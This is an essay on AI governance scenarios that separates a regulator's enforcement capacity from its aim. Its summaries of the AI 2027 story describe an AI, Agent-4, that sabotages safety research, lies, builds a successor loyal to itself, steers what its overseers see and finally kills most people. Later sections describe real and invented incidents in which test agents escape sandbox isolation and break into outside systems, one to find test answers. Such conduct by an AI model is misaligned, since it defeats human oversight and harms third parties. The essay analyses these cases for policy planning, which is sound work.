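In Light-Touch, the government leaves AI companies mostly alone. It has much more capacity in the National Project, where the rated risk of misuse falls from high to low, but loss of control stays high and war and bad lock-in both get worse. A scale that ran only from weak to strong governance would still count the move as progress. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capacity, because the National Project also races harder. The ratings are also Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and they openly favour a halt. Someone with more confidence in safety research might lower the National Project's score for loss of control, but would still have to explain why a government-led race would not increase the risk of war.

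Off Switch and Halt has two parts. The off switch is the technical, legal and institutional machinery for shutting down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. The halt is a decision to use it, perhaps for decades, until researchers know how to build advanced AI safely. Barnett and Scher recommend building the switch now, even though governments don't agree on a halt. They argue that people who doubt their view of the risks should support the switch too, because it would also help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities.

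Barnett and Scher in effect ask for capacity first and leave part of the aim for later. That may be good politics, but it creates the scenario's main governance risk. They acknowledge that someone could abuse the switch "for authoritarian ends", and think careful design and enforcement by many countries can reduce this risk. A government that dominated the inspectors, for instance, might close its rivals' data centres and spare its own. Barnett and Scher raise the problem only in passing, in one sentence, and do not build a scenario around it.

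Under Light-Touch, Barnett and Scher think the government might require companies to protect their models from foreign spies, and help them do it, while leaving chief executives in charge of everything else. Such a rule could be well enforced, and it would reduce the theft that they expect to worsen the race, but it would do nothing about a dangerous model that was never stolen.

In Threat of Sabotage, China and the United States slow AI development because each threatens to interfere with the other's projects. Their motive is the balance of power, and safer AI development is partly a side effect. The arrangement needs security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for the rival state to observe and sabotage the projects. There are no rules for developers, so the scenario contains no misaimed regime, though it does include some protection that nobody designed for AI safety.

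### One committee, two endings

The story by Kokotajlo and colleagues follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which automates most of its AI research in 2027. By then, the US government already controls much of the company's work, mostly to protect secrets. It requires security clearances, tightens export controls on chips, and makes OpenBrain restrict its internet connections. It also wiretaps employees and catches the last Chinese spy that way. The clearance process pushes out employees who sympathise with AI safety, because officials fear they might become whistleblowers. This increases the risk of loss of control, since those employees were probably among the most likely to raise an alarm.

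Britain's agreement with OpenBrain fails because of its wording. OpenBrain promised to show its models to the UK's AI safety institute before deployment, but it defined deployment as release to outside users. It keeps its best models for its own research, so it can honour the agreement while the British government learns nothing about them.

One of those models, Agent-4, has developed goals of its own, and researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their safety work. A whistleblower leaks their memo in October 2027, and the government responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The government is worried about AI systems with the wrong goals, a private company with too much power, and job losses. The committee hears a case for stopping all internal use of Agent-4, but also hears that the evidence is inconclusive and that China's leading company is only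 two months behind.

The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the Race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the Slowdown ending. It has the same powers in both, so the difference comes from how two of its ten members vote. No other pair of scenarios in these sets separates aim from capacity as clearly.

After the vote in the Race ending, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the problem. OpenBrain has done everything the committee asked, so the failure lies in what the committee asked for. Agent-4 then designs a successor that serves Agent-4 and is good enough at office politics to control what evidence the committee sees. The committee gives the successor more autonomy in order to beat China. By mid-2028, officials almost always accept its recommendations, and in 2030 AI kills nearly everyone. Kokotajlo and colleagues put the last plausible chance for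 humans to keep control in December 2027, only two months after the vote. The regime starts out capable but misaimed, and then loses its capacity because of its poor aim.

The committee could have slowed down and put tighter limits on Agent-4 while researchers checked whether it was dangerous. This happens in the other ending, where copies of Agent-4 keep working but lose their shared memory. The committee chose its aim when it put a two-month lead over China ahead of that check. The evidence against Agent-4 was circumstantial, and a sensible committee could have voted to continue and been unlucky, but the verdict doesn't rely on hindsight because the committee could have taken these precautions without knowing whether Agent-4 was dangerous.

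In the Slowdown ending, OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, who catch copies of Agent-4 telling contradictory lies. The company shuts Agent-4 down and replaces it with a system that reasons in plain English. This regime is well aimed at preventing loss of control, though less so later on. The President chooses a strategy called "We win, they lose" over a deal with China, and OpenBrain refuses when some researchers beg for more time before the next system. The AI turns out to be safe, but a stricter coder could call that partly luck and give the ending a passing mention.

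### Who controls the safe AI?

The Slowdown ending looks very different if the danger is entrenched rule. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the President effectively shuts down the AGI projects of the five companies trailing it and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent. The enlarged committee has ten to twenty members, including the President, and must approve any change to the written rules that the AI systems are trained to follow.

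As a safeguard, every committee member can read the records of the others' conversations with the AI, so nobody can secretly get its help in plotting against a colleague. This protects the members from one another, but people outside the committee must rely on the members' goodwill and fear of exposure. Before the 2028 election, the committee gives both major parties equal access to the AI, partly out of idealism and partly because somebody might blow the whistle if it didn't. When the opposition candidate argues that Congress should control the AI, the Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow.

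Kokotajlo and colleagues give this world a mostly happy future, with cures for many diseases, a basic income and no great war. It also has a superintelligent surveillance system, used mostly against real crime, and a world government under obvious American control. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the same team's later work, describe the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. The second description fits even though the rulers turn out to be fairly kind, because nobody could have stopped them if they had not been.

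Kokotajlo and colleagues stress that the Slowdown ending is a forecast, not a recommendation. They wrote the Race ending first, then added a more hopeful branch from roughly the same starting point. The two endings therefore show that a small group of forecasters finds a capable but misaimed regime plausible, but not how likely one is. Barnett and Scher's support for this view is not fully independent, since they cite this story and earlier arguments for a national project.

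### Strict rules for another purpose

The two-sentence Regulation entry in *60+ Possible Futures* is the plainest description of strong rules with a purpose other than preventing catastrophe. Humanity enforces strong rules on AI, mostly to combat discrimination, unfairness and job losses. Companies cannot deploy their models for any real use, research becomes unprofitable, and nobody builds AGI. Of the list's ten futures in which people prevent AGI, this is the only one in which rules made for other problems prevent it.

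This regime is not intended to prevent loss of control. But aim depends on what a regime enforces, and full compliance with this one removes the danger. Regulation is therefore not a case of capable but misaimed governance, though it comes close.

The result depends on the assumption that research ends when products become illegal. A military might pay for research without needing a product to sell. A company might also train models for use inside its own laboratories, as OpenBrain does. Either change would make the entry a central case of a capable but misaimed regime, with inspectors checking every hiring tool and chatbot on the market while a laboratory that sells nothing builds the dangerous system. A planner could write this version in an afternoon and use it to test whether a country's rules cover AI that is used only inside the laboratory that built it.

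In the Surveillance entry, a world government recognises that AGI would be dangerous, successfully bans research on it, and records every keystroke, voice command and research meeting. Another entry, Successful Treaty, describes a strictly enforced limit on computing power that gives the same protection, and does not mention recording everybody. The two regimes are equally well aimed at preventing loss of control, but Surveillance also gives its rulers the means to crush any opposition. An analyst who scored the regimes only on loss of control would rate them the same.

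US Government AI resembles the National Project, except that the technology works as intended. The US government nationalises OpenAI and Anthropic, wins a race with China, and effectively rules the world, with American values built into the AI. In a companion entry, China wins instead. The list groups its futures by whether AGI exists, whether people survive, and how much they and the universe change. Both entries are among the futures in which humanity survives, alongside one in which humanity gets its best possible future. These headings group very different kinds of rule together, as a governance scale would if it didn't measure aim.

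### The 2026 plan and the evidence from games

In AI Futures Project's new scenario, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 by agreeing to a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. *Introducing Plan A*, a post by one of the writers of the 2027 story, calls a joint regulatory regime the linchpin of the plan.

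According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan addresses loss of control, concentrated power in countries and companies, mass job losses, and the shortage of time for governments to work out policy. Rodriguez and Cox add that the countries use the extra decade to solve alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible. On these descriptions, the regime is capable and well aimed at both loss of control and concentrated power. The AI Futures Project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction, so it is unsurprising that the regime targets the dangers the group fears.

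A recommendation cannot show how the same treaty, inspectors and verification might go wrong, but a planner could find out by changing only what the inspectors look for. If they checked that neither country was getting ahead of the other but not whether either country's systems were safe, both governments could comply fully and still lose control of their AI.

In AI Futures Project's other 2026 scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, OpenBrain has two strong American rivals, each only a month behind it. A committee with authority over OpenBrain alone would have much less capacity in that world, since pausing OpenBrain would let a rival take the lead.

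Games offer a partial check on what individual authors imagine, because the players make the decisions. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which participants play governments and technology companies racing to build advanced AI. Government policy in the games is usually slow and reactive. Companies often emphasise safety to governments but neglect it internally. Players usually cooperate only when a government nationalises companies or forms a partnership with them, and even then deception is common.

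The governments in the game mostly fail for lack of capacity. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list twelve recurring patterns, and none is a government effectively enforcing the wrong rules. But the game starts from a race, and the lessons come from the recollections of three facilitators, who may have found a slow government easier to notice than a badly aimed one.

### Wrong danger or self-serving rulers?

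Some of these capable regimes miss the danger because their leaders are worried about something else, while others protect the leaders' own position. Both kinds may be misaimed, but they need different remedies.

Before October 2027, the officials who oversee OpenBrain are preoccupied with spies. They are not trying to let AI escape human control, and better information might change their minds. In the Slowdown ending, OpenBrain's leaders shut down Agent-4 once they have proof that it is lying. A regime like this needs independent testing and protection for whistleblowers. Rulers who mainly want to stay in power may already have the information and a reason to hide it, so they need checks that they cannot remove, such as courts and elections. Giving more capacity to officials preoccupied with spies might only waste money, but it would make self-serving rulers harder to replace.

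Motives are hard to tell apart, even for the people who have them. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine executives and officials who are tempted to take over the world but never think of it in those terms. An executive thinks he must act before the President makes the AI systems personally loyal to himself, while the President thinks he is taking control back from an unelected chief executive. Each believes he is preventing a danger, so an analyst will learn little from a regime's stated purpose and should ask who can overrule the regime, who can read its records, and how anyone could dismantle it.

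Self-serving rulers can still aim to prevent loss of control. A dictator whose AI escapes control is likely to lose power along with everyone else, so he has a strong reason to prevent it. Sometimes one measure also helps prevent both loss of control and a seizure of power. In the Slowdown ending, researchers who can read an AI system's reasoning can spot hidden loyalty to a conspirator as well as the system's own plans, which is one reason nobody on the committee attempts a coup. Protection against one danger no longer brings protection against the other when rulers see AI mainly as a way to beat their rivals, as in the National Project, or when they prevent AGI by watching everybody.

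Rulers can also mean well, pay attention to the right danger and still choose badly. In Value Lock-in AI, another entry in *60+ Possible Futures*, an AI system follows the values people held in 2027. People later decide that those values were poor, but by then nobody can stop the system from spreading them across the universe. The committee in the Slowdown ending nearly makes the same mistake. It wonders whether the AI should serve all humans or just Americans, and whether there should be safeguards against the committee itself, but mostly avoids answering. For a regime with that much power, planners should record whether anyone could still change its aim after finding a mistake.

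## Why do scenario builders tend to assume that more regulation is safer?

The coded scenarios support this hypothesis less than one might expect. If builders assumed that more regulation always made people safer, their stories should include powerful regulators who keep AI safe, but none of the twelve government and think-tank scenarios does. Augmented Growth comes closest, with shared safety standards that some countries may be evading. In Take-Off and Transformation Economy, the US government has great power over the leading developers, but GO-Science doesn't credit that power with making AI safe. Most of the other scenarios have no capable regime, so they couldn't show one with the wrong aim.

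Eight of the ten catastrophic-risk scenarios have a capable regime, and in five of those eight the regime is misaimed with respect to loss of control, entrenched rule or both. These scenario builders plainly don't think a more powerful government is always safer.

The assumption is easier to find in headings and summaries than in the scenarios themselves. CFR put its respondents' expectation of fragmented rules under a heading about failure. One of GO-Science's key findings in 2026 is that AI could cause serious, "potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". If having no regime is dangerous, some regime would help, but not necessarily every regime. GO-Science seems aware of this, since it writes elsewhere that better futures are possible with "the right intervention". That leaves the narrower question of why scenario builders so often specify how much governance there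 is but not what it aims to do. There are at least five plausible explanations, most with little evidence.

### Enforcement is easier to see than aim

An outsider can find out whether a law is binding, how large its fines are and whether anyone has paid one. To judge the law's aim, they need to know what danger is at issue and how it could come about, and have some idea which of those routes the law would block. Scenario builders who lack that knowledge may record only whether the law is binding and how it is enforced.

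CFR's *AI Global Order Survey*, the questionnaire behind the four worlds of 2035, fits this explanation. It defined coherent governance by common rules and enforcement, then asked respondents how confident they were in their estimate. CFR therefore learned how sure respondents were about the amount of governance but nothing about its purpose.

Regulators also favour criteria they can measure. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) criticises the 2023 US executive order for using 10^26 computing operations as a trigger for regulation, because this equates the scale of computation with danger. The governments in Plateau use the same threshold for their ban on open models.

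The harms of a badly aimed rule are also hard to see. Sarma and colleagues list several, including compliance costs that favour large companies over start-ups and constraints that severely limit defensive uses of current AI tools. They describe these harms as diffuse and delayed, which makes them easy to underweight beside more vivid ones. If a rule stopped a hospital's security staff from using AI to find software flaws, it would weaken the hospital's defences against cyberattack, but an investigator of the next attack would probably blame the attackers and the old software.

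The difficulty of observing aim better explains why surveys and indices leave it out than why stories do, because an author who invents a country can decide what its inspectors do. Researchers could test this explanation by giving independent raters the same laws and the same named danger, then asking them to rate both aim and enforcement. If the raters agreed about aim as closely as they agreed about enforcement, difficulty of observation could not explain why builders leave aim out. Prabhakar and colleagues scored coverage of serious risks from official documents, so aim can be observed at least on paper.

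### The sponsor's own rules

Governments sponsor or help run a lot of scenario work. GO-Science produced its 2026 scenarios with two other parts of the UK government, the AI Security Institute and the technology department. Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios* reports on a workshop that a Canadian think tank held jointly with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. Officials may find it easier to imagine a future with too little regulation than one in which their own agency works hard on the wrong problem.

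In the UK set, a written rule has a similar effect. The scenarios "do not account for any policy intervention from the UK government", so departments can test their own policies against them. The health department, for example, could add a requirement that hospitals buy only AI systems that have passed a government security test, and ask what changes in each scenario.

As a side effect, none of the five narratives can include a British regime with the wrong aim. The one clear example of such a regime, in Take-Off, is American, so a British official who reads it will see another government, not a British agency, using great power for the wrong purpose.

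The rule excludes good British regimes as well as bad ones, so it can't by itself make regulation look protective. The bias is more likely to enter later, in the workshop, when a department adds its policy to a scenario full of unsolved problems. The policy then looks like a remedy, and the people adding it may well have designed it.

The rule may also remove public pressure, one of the more likely sources of bad regulation, from the scenarios. GO-Science notes that public trust could become one of the most important influences on AI adoption, particularly if it leads to significant government intervention, but it puts government interventions out of scope. In Slow Burn, populist parties campaign against AI, but the scenario doesn't describe how a British government would respond. It might pass rules that voters notice, such as labels on chatbots, and leave the hospitals exposed.

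A department can correct for this without giving up the rule. After testing its security requirement as intended, it can test a second version in which every hospital complies but the government checks paperwork instead of security. This would also partly address the criticism in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that the UK set explores possible worlds and pays less attention to action and capabilities. Sarma and colleagues give another reason to test the second version. Planners tend to anchor on comfortable futures, while planning for inconvenient ones often produces tools that also work in easier conditions.

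Sponsorship can't be the whole explanation, because CFR is not a government and its slider also leaves out purpose. The privately written catastrophic-risk scenarios contain many more misaimed regimes than the UK sets, but they also cover a different subject. A fairer comparison would have government and private teams write scenarios about the same danger. If both teams included misaimed regimes equally often, and the government team set them at home as readily as abroad, sponsorship would look unimportant.

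### One label for a short workshop

A group may spend a whole afternoon trying to agree on what AI rules are for. If the group uses the labels "weak governance" and "strong governance" instead, a security researcher and a civil rights lawyer can both accept them and move on, even though each has a different regime in mind.

The only direct evidence of time pressure is a remark in GO-Science's 2023 work on frontier AI, which thanked more than 50 experts for contributing, "often with unreasonable deadlines". This shows that the experts were rushed, but not that the rush affected how they described governance.

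The procedure does give builders a reason to use few axes. GO-Science started in 2023 with five axes, whose extremes make 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones to get a shortlist of 13, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. Splitting one axis into capacity and aim would have doubled the starting number to 64. GO-Science did give job displacement its own axis in 2026, but only after peer review.

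Some of the clearest statements of purpose come from the quickest format, which counts against this explanation. The entries in *60+ Possible Futures* are only a couple of sentences long, yet the one called Regulation specifies that its rules are mostly about discrimination, unfairness and job losses. A workshop organiser could test the explanation by giving half the groups an extra hour and the other half an extra question, "What are these rules for?" If only the question made a difference, the problem would be that the worksheet doesn't ask about purpose, rather than a lack of time.

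### Starting from a world without restraint

Many arguments about catastrophe begin with developers racing and nobody stopping them, so any restraint looks like an improvement. In Oldenburg and Papyshev's reading of *The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), humanity either adopts strict global controls quickly or loses control and faces annihilation.

Simple arithmetic shows how a model can build this in. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe with no regime is 10 percent, and a modeller assumes that

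**danger = starting danger × (1 − capacity)**

A regime with a capacity of 0.6 then cuts the danger to 4 percent, and a stronger regime always cuts it further. But the modeller has silently set aim to 1, the best possible value. Putting aim back gives

**danger = starting danger × (1 − capacity × aim)**

With the same capacity and an aim of 0.3, the danger is 8.2 percent. With an aim of −0.3 it rises to 11.8 percent, which is worse than having no regime. (All these numbers are invented.)

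The coded scenarios count against this explanation, at least in its simple form. If it were right, authors who worry about catastrophe would be the least likely to imagine harmful regimes, but they imagined five of the six central cases. For example, Barnett and Scher work at MIRI, and their US National Project is a powerful government effort that makes most of the rated risks high.

Barnett and Scher's scenarios suggest that they think more restraint on AI development is safer, which is different from thinking that more government control is safer. A scale from weak to strong governance doesn't distinguish government control that slows developers down from control that speeds them up, as in the National Project. A reader who places the scenarios on such a scale may therefore attribute to Barnett and Scher a view they don't hold.

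Sarma and colleagues warn that if the possible loss is large enough, someone can defend almost any additional spending on safety by pointing to a catastrophic risk. The same argument could excuse a poorly aimed rule, since even a tiny chance of preventing extinction may seem to justify it. This reasoning leaves out the chance that the rule makes extinction more likely.

### A corner that is clearly good

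Readers remember four contrasting stories more easily if one is clearly the best. When governance is an axis, the strong-governance end is an obvious place to put that story.

GO-Science's scenario set offers some support, although it has six axes and therefore no literal corners. Augmented Growth is the only 2026 scenario with entirely new themes, and GO-Science added it "to help provide a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities". It is also the one in which allies agree on shared safety standards. So the builders included more governance when they wanted a more hopeful story. They may have included the standards for other reasons, because the scenario's economic boom would provide balance without them.

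CFR also gave its coherent worlds more appealing names ("Inclusive Governance" and "Regulated Bipolarity") than the other two ("Fragmented Multipolarity" and "Contested Hegemony"), even though the questionnaire doesn't describe what the coherent worlds' rules would do.

But GO-Science also describes mostly safe worlds that are not the best governed. Transformation Economy has very little global cooperation, and Slow Burn has only a middling amount. To find out how much the storytelling matters, CFR could show one group of respondents the four worlds with their names and another group only the positions on the axes. If both groups chose the same world as the most stable, the appealing names would not explain the choice.

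### Why the assumption rarely meets a test

The five mechanisms would matter little if builders regularly discovered their mistakes. The review by Sarma and colleagues suggests they don't, but it is not a systematic review, and it covers methods for forecasting AGI more than scenario writing.

Forecasters can't yet check their predictions about AGI, because AGI hasn't arrived. Most of the influential models come from single teams or individuals, and independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results. AGI governance scenarios have the same weakness, because nobody can yet look back at a set of scenarios from 2023 and see whether its well-regulated world turned out to be safe.

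Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. If five groups build scenarios on a weak-to-strong scale, their agreement may be much weaker evidence for the scale than five independent judgments would be, because the groups may have read one another's work or consulted the same experts.

Forecasts can change what happens, too. Moore's Law began as an observation about the number of components on a chip, and then the semiconductor industry adopted it as a roadmap. According to Sarma and colleagues, a frightening forecast about AI may provoke regulatory responses that alter events in unintended ways. Legislators who have read that the danger is too few rules may pass new ones quickly, with little thought about what those rules should target.

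They propose to remedy this by asking conditional questions. An official who knows that an event has a 20 percent chance still doesn't know whether a particular decision would change that chance. CFR asked how likely a binding treaty was by 2035. It could also have asked how much a treaty on model testing would reduce the chance of a severe cyberattack, and asked the same about a treaty on chatbot labels. If respondents expected very different effects from the two treaties, CFR would have direct evidence that the amount of regulation alone is a poor guide to safety.

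### The same scale with the sign reversed

Many critics of AI regulation assume instead that more regulation makes things worse. They can use the same weak-to-strong scale with the good and bad ends swapped.

Oldenburg and Papyshev compare three texts, each representing a camp in the debate over AI risk. MIRI's statement represents people who fear extinction. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen, represents accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible. The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents scholars who focus on harms AI already causes, such as surveillance and bias. The table's last column is an inference from Oldenburg and Papyshev's account.

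| Camp | Main danger | What it wants from regulation | A regime it would consider misaimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Superintelligence that wipes out humanity | A global halt or strict limits | One that checks hiring tools while laboratories build superintelligence |
| Andreessen | Stagnation | As little as possible | Nearly any regime that slows technology down |
| DAIR | AI that entrenches inequality | Accountability to affected communities, and a right to refuse harmful systems | One that prepares for superintelligence while present harms continue |

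A single scale of regulatory strength puts MIRI and DAIR on the same side, because both want limits on developers, and Andreessen on the other. It would represent Andreessen's disagreement with the other two fairly well, but not the disagreement between MIRI and DAIR about which danger the limits should address.

The comparison uses only one text per camp, and all three are manifestos or close to it, a form that encourages writers to sound certain. DAIR's text is mainly about how to conduct research, so it is weak evidence of what this camp wants from legislators. Oldenburg and Papyshev find versions of all three outlooks in government policy but acknowledge that they don't know how the ideas got there, so their study is stronger evidence that the three positions exist than that they determine what governments do.

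The Internet Governance Project, a research group that the scholar Milton Mueller co-founded, makes a more detailed case against regulating advanced models. Its review of a draft report for California's governor criticizes both the aim and the strength of such regulation. The review argues that an error in an AI flight-control system could kill hundreds of people, so regulators need rules designed for flight control, and that generic rules for every use of AI "will miss the target". It also objects to strong central authority over a technology's development, which it calls "a recipe for clunky tech and preserving the status quo".

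The draft report had claimed that governments missed a chance to secure the internet in the 1970s. According to the review, regulators in 1975, before personal computers or the internet protocol, would have been wrong about most of the problems, and telephone companies would have used the controls to protect their revenue. Early regulation is likely to have poor aim because nobody knows enough yet, and strong regulation attracts people who want to redirect it for their own benefit.

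This argument is reasonable, and the earlier formula for protection shows how its conclusion can follow. If a critic expects an aim of −0.2, raising capacity from 0.3 to 0.6 lowers protection from −0.06 to −0.12, so the critic should oppose the increase. For a supporter who expects an aim of 0.5, the same increase raises protection from 0.15 to 0.30. Both use the same arithmetic but expect different aims, and they never have to defend those expectations when they debate "more" or "less" regulation.

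Part of the critic's estimate depends on facts that may have changed. The Internet Governance Project found no evidence that advanced models had fundamentally changed threats such as malware. GO-Science reports that AI systems crossed critical thresholds in 2025, citing a developer's announcement about the risk of severe misuse. If the developer was right, rules about models are better aimed than the review supposed, though the point about telephone companies applies equally to large AI companies. The review also welcomes legal protection for outside researchers who test models for flaws, a rule that almost anyone would consider well aimed.

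### When is "more is safer" good enough?

Assuming that more regulation is safer is reasonable when every regime being compared addresses the same danger with a measure that works. Suppose all the scenarios ban training the most dangerous models and differ only in whether inspectors can see 60 or 90 percent of the world's large data centres. The scenario with 90 percent is safer with respect to loss of control. The planner should still check that the added powers don't worsen another danger, since inspectors who can see almost everything could also help a government entrench itself.

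The assumption also holds fairly well for some early investments. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments build technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track trends, and forums for international coordination, which they consider worthwhile whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. A government that can test models and follow trends is also more likely to notice if its rules address the wrong danger. Sarma and colleagues are more cautious about aggressive near-term safety requirements, which they think make sense only if advanced AI arrives soon.

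The simplification becomes risky when the scenarios cover different legislatures, election results or responses to an accident, because each can change what a regulator works on. A builder who still wants one scale can write the assumption beside it, for example, "At every point on this axis, the agency tests models for cyber capability." Anyone who doubts this then knows which part of the scenario to change.

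## What does a two-by-two of capacity and aim add?

A scenario builder who can't say in advance what the regulator will work on has to let the regulator's task vary between scenarios. The easiest way is to cross an axis for capacity with an axis for aim, which gives four kinds of regime. The examples below use severe cyberattack as the reference danger, including attacks by an AI agent that escapes its developer's control.

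| | Low capacity | High capacity |
|---|---|---|
| **Well aimed** | **Weak and well aimed:** a few officials look for dangerous agents and can only ask developers to cooperate | **Strong and well aimed:** a large agency looks for dangerous agents and can make developers stop |
| **Misaimed** | **Weak and misaimed:** a few officials ask developers to label their chatbots | **Strong and misaimed:** a large agency makes every developer label its chatbots |

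The bottom right cell is the capable but misaimed regime, which a single strength scale would place beside the regime above it.

Planners have used this format for decades, though they disagree about who devised it. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007) credits Pierre Wack, who worked at Shell in the 1970s. Schultz, Crews and Lum (2012), writing in the Journal of Futures Studies, credit Jay Ogilvy. Both credit Peter Schwartz's 1991 book, *The Art of the Long View*, with making the method popular. Futuribles' *Scenario Building* recommends it as quick and flexible.

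The UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, tells planners to make the ends of each axis "clear and specific". Its own example runs from "Rapid, equitable adoption" of AI to "Slow, uneven adoption", which mixes speed with fairness. A weak-to-strong scale of governance mixes capacity with aim in a similar way.

### One break-in, four regulators

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, AI models being tested at the company got around the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

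An invented version of this event shows how the four regulators differ. A developer is testing an unreleased agent's hacking skills on an isolated computer system. On a Friday night the agent finds a flaw in the isolation software, reaches the internet and breaks into a company that runs appointment software for hospitals, to look for the answers to its test. On Monday the company notices strange logins and tells the press. The developer shuts the agent down but does not find the flaw, and plans to resume testing the following week.

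| | Weak and well aimed | Strong and well aimed | Weak and misaimed | Strong and misaimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What it can see** | A one-page report, which the law requires within a day | The same report, plus the developer's records and the agent itself | Newspaper stories | Any document it demands, but the developer owes it no report |
| **What it can order** | Nothing | A fine, or a halt to testing or release | Nothing | The same as its well-aimed counterpart, but only to enforce labelling |
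| **What it does** | Asks for the records, gets a refusal and publishes a warning | Halts the tests, finds the flaw and alerts other developers that use the same software | Writes to ask whether the agent identified itself as a machine | Fines the developer because the agent did not identify itself as a machine |
| **What happens next** | Testing resumes, and another agent escapes through the flaw | Testing resumes six weeks later, after the developer has repaired the flaw | Testing resumes, and another agent escapes through the flaw | Another agent escapes through the flaw and labels all its messages correctly |

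A second break-in happens in three of the four cells. Investigators could tell those three apart only by asking whether the rules gave the regulator any reason to look at the test, and whether it could have stopped the test if it had looked.

The strong and misaimed regulator may get the most favorable press coverage of the four, because it collects a large fine within weeks, but the hospitals are no safer than if it had three staff. Even the strong and well-aimed regulator doesn't prevent the first break-in, which would require inspecting the isolation software before the test began.

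### Which policy does each cell call for?

The weak but well-aimed regulator needs more staff and powers. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that if incident reports sit in an agency with limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting but gets little of the benefit. They list what a regulator would want to know after an incident like the one at Hugging Face, including how hard it was to escape the test environment, how long the developer took to notice and whether there had been earlier warnings. Existing US state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary.

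Legal powers and staff can also grow at different speeds. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, access models to evaluate them and require a developer to reduce a risk. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Next Web counted 36 people in the unit that would use these powers. Hiring is probably more urgent for that unit than another law.

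The AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes a report about agents that took over a dormant website in the spring. A Commission spokesperson would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

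The strong and misaimed regulator needs a changed mandate, because more inspectors would only check more labels. Legislators could add tests inside developers' own laboratories to its task without changing its budget or powers. The agency would then look more like the weak and well-aimed regulator until it had retrained or replaced some of its label inspectors.

A weak and misaimed regulator needs both more capacity and better aim, and California is close to this case. Its law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. According to Mission Local, an official there said the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena had expected this. Three of the law's four kinds of incident require actual injury or damage. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows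 a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and it excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it.

If OpenAI complied with the law by not reporting, a larger emergency services office would still have received nothing, because the fault lay in the law's coverage, which is a matter of aim. California's legislators did have catastrophe in mind, but they chose a threshold that leaves out the warnings. The state also seems short of capacity. The legislator who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee said in August that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Arnold and Llerena therefore recommend wider coverage as well as investigative powers and expert staff. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that OpenAI itself has asked for a tougher law.

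When a regulator needs both more power and a new mandate, the order matters. If legislators add powers first, they create a strong regulator with the wrong aim, which may then defend its existing task. They can avoid this by changing the mandate first or, as Australia plans to do, by making both changes in one law. In November 2026, after an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of the public health insurance system, Australia's prime minister announced mandatory reporting of AI systems that behave in unintended ways. He also announced a new regulator with power to evaluate models and impose heavy penalties, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí*, a Czech account of a Reuters report. The government doesn't intend to put the bill to parliament until 2027, so the regulator may still end up with less than he promised.

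A strong and well-aimed regulator needs more than a stable budget to stay that way. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that EU law required a report of the Hugging Face break-in but may not require one for future incidents. The rules could therefore become less well aimed even if their wording stays the same. Keeping them well aimed would include checking, after each new incident anywhere in the world, whether the country's own rules would have covered it.

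Reporting is also only part of a response. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the break-in, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that EU rules don't require an independent investigation. A regulator that receives every report but relies on the developer's explanation could miss the flaw in the isolation software.

### When a regulator does several jobs

The matrix classifies a regime as well aimed or misaimed, but most real regimes are a mixture. The EU's AI Office, which shares enforcement with national authorities, has some of the duties of both the testing agency and the labelling agency. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that new rules requiring chatbots to tell users that they are machines took effect on the day enforcement began. Fortune (2026) describes the EU's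 new team as looking out for sexually explicit material, fake images and cyber threats to public infrastructure.

An analyst can place such a regulator partway along the aim axis, based on how much of its enforcement effort reduces the danger. That position can change without any new law. After a scandal about fake images in an election, managers might move ten of the unit's 36 people to that problem, and the EU's protection against escaped agents would fall even though the unit's powers and headcount stayed the same. A planner could build a useful scenario around that decision.

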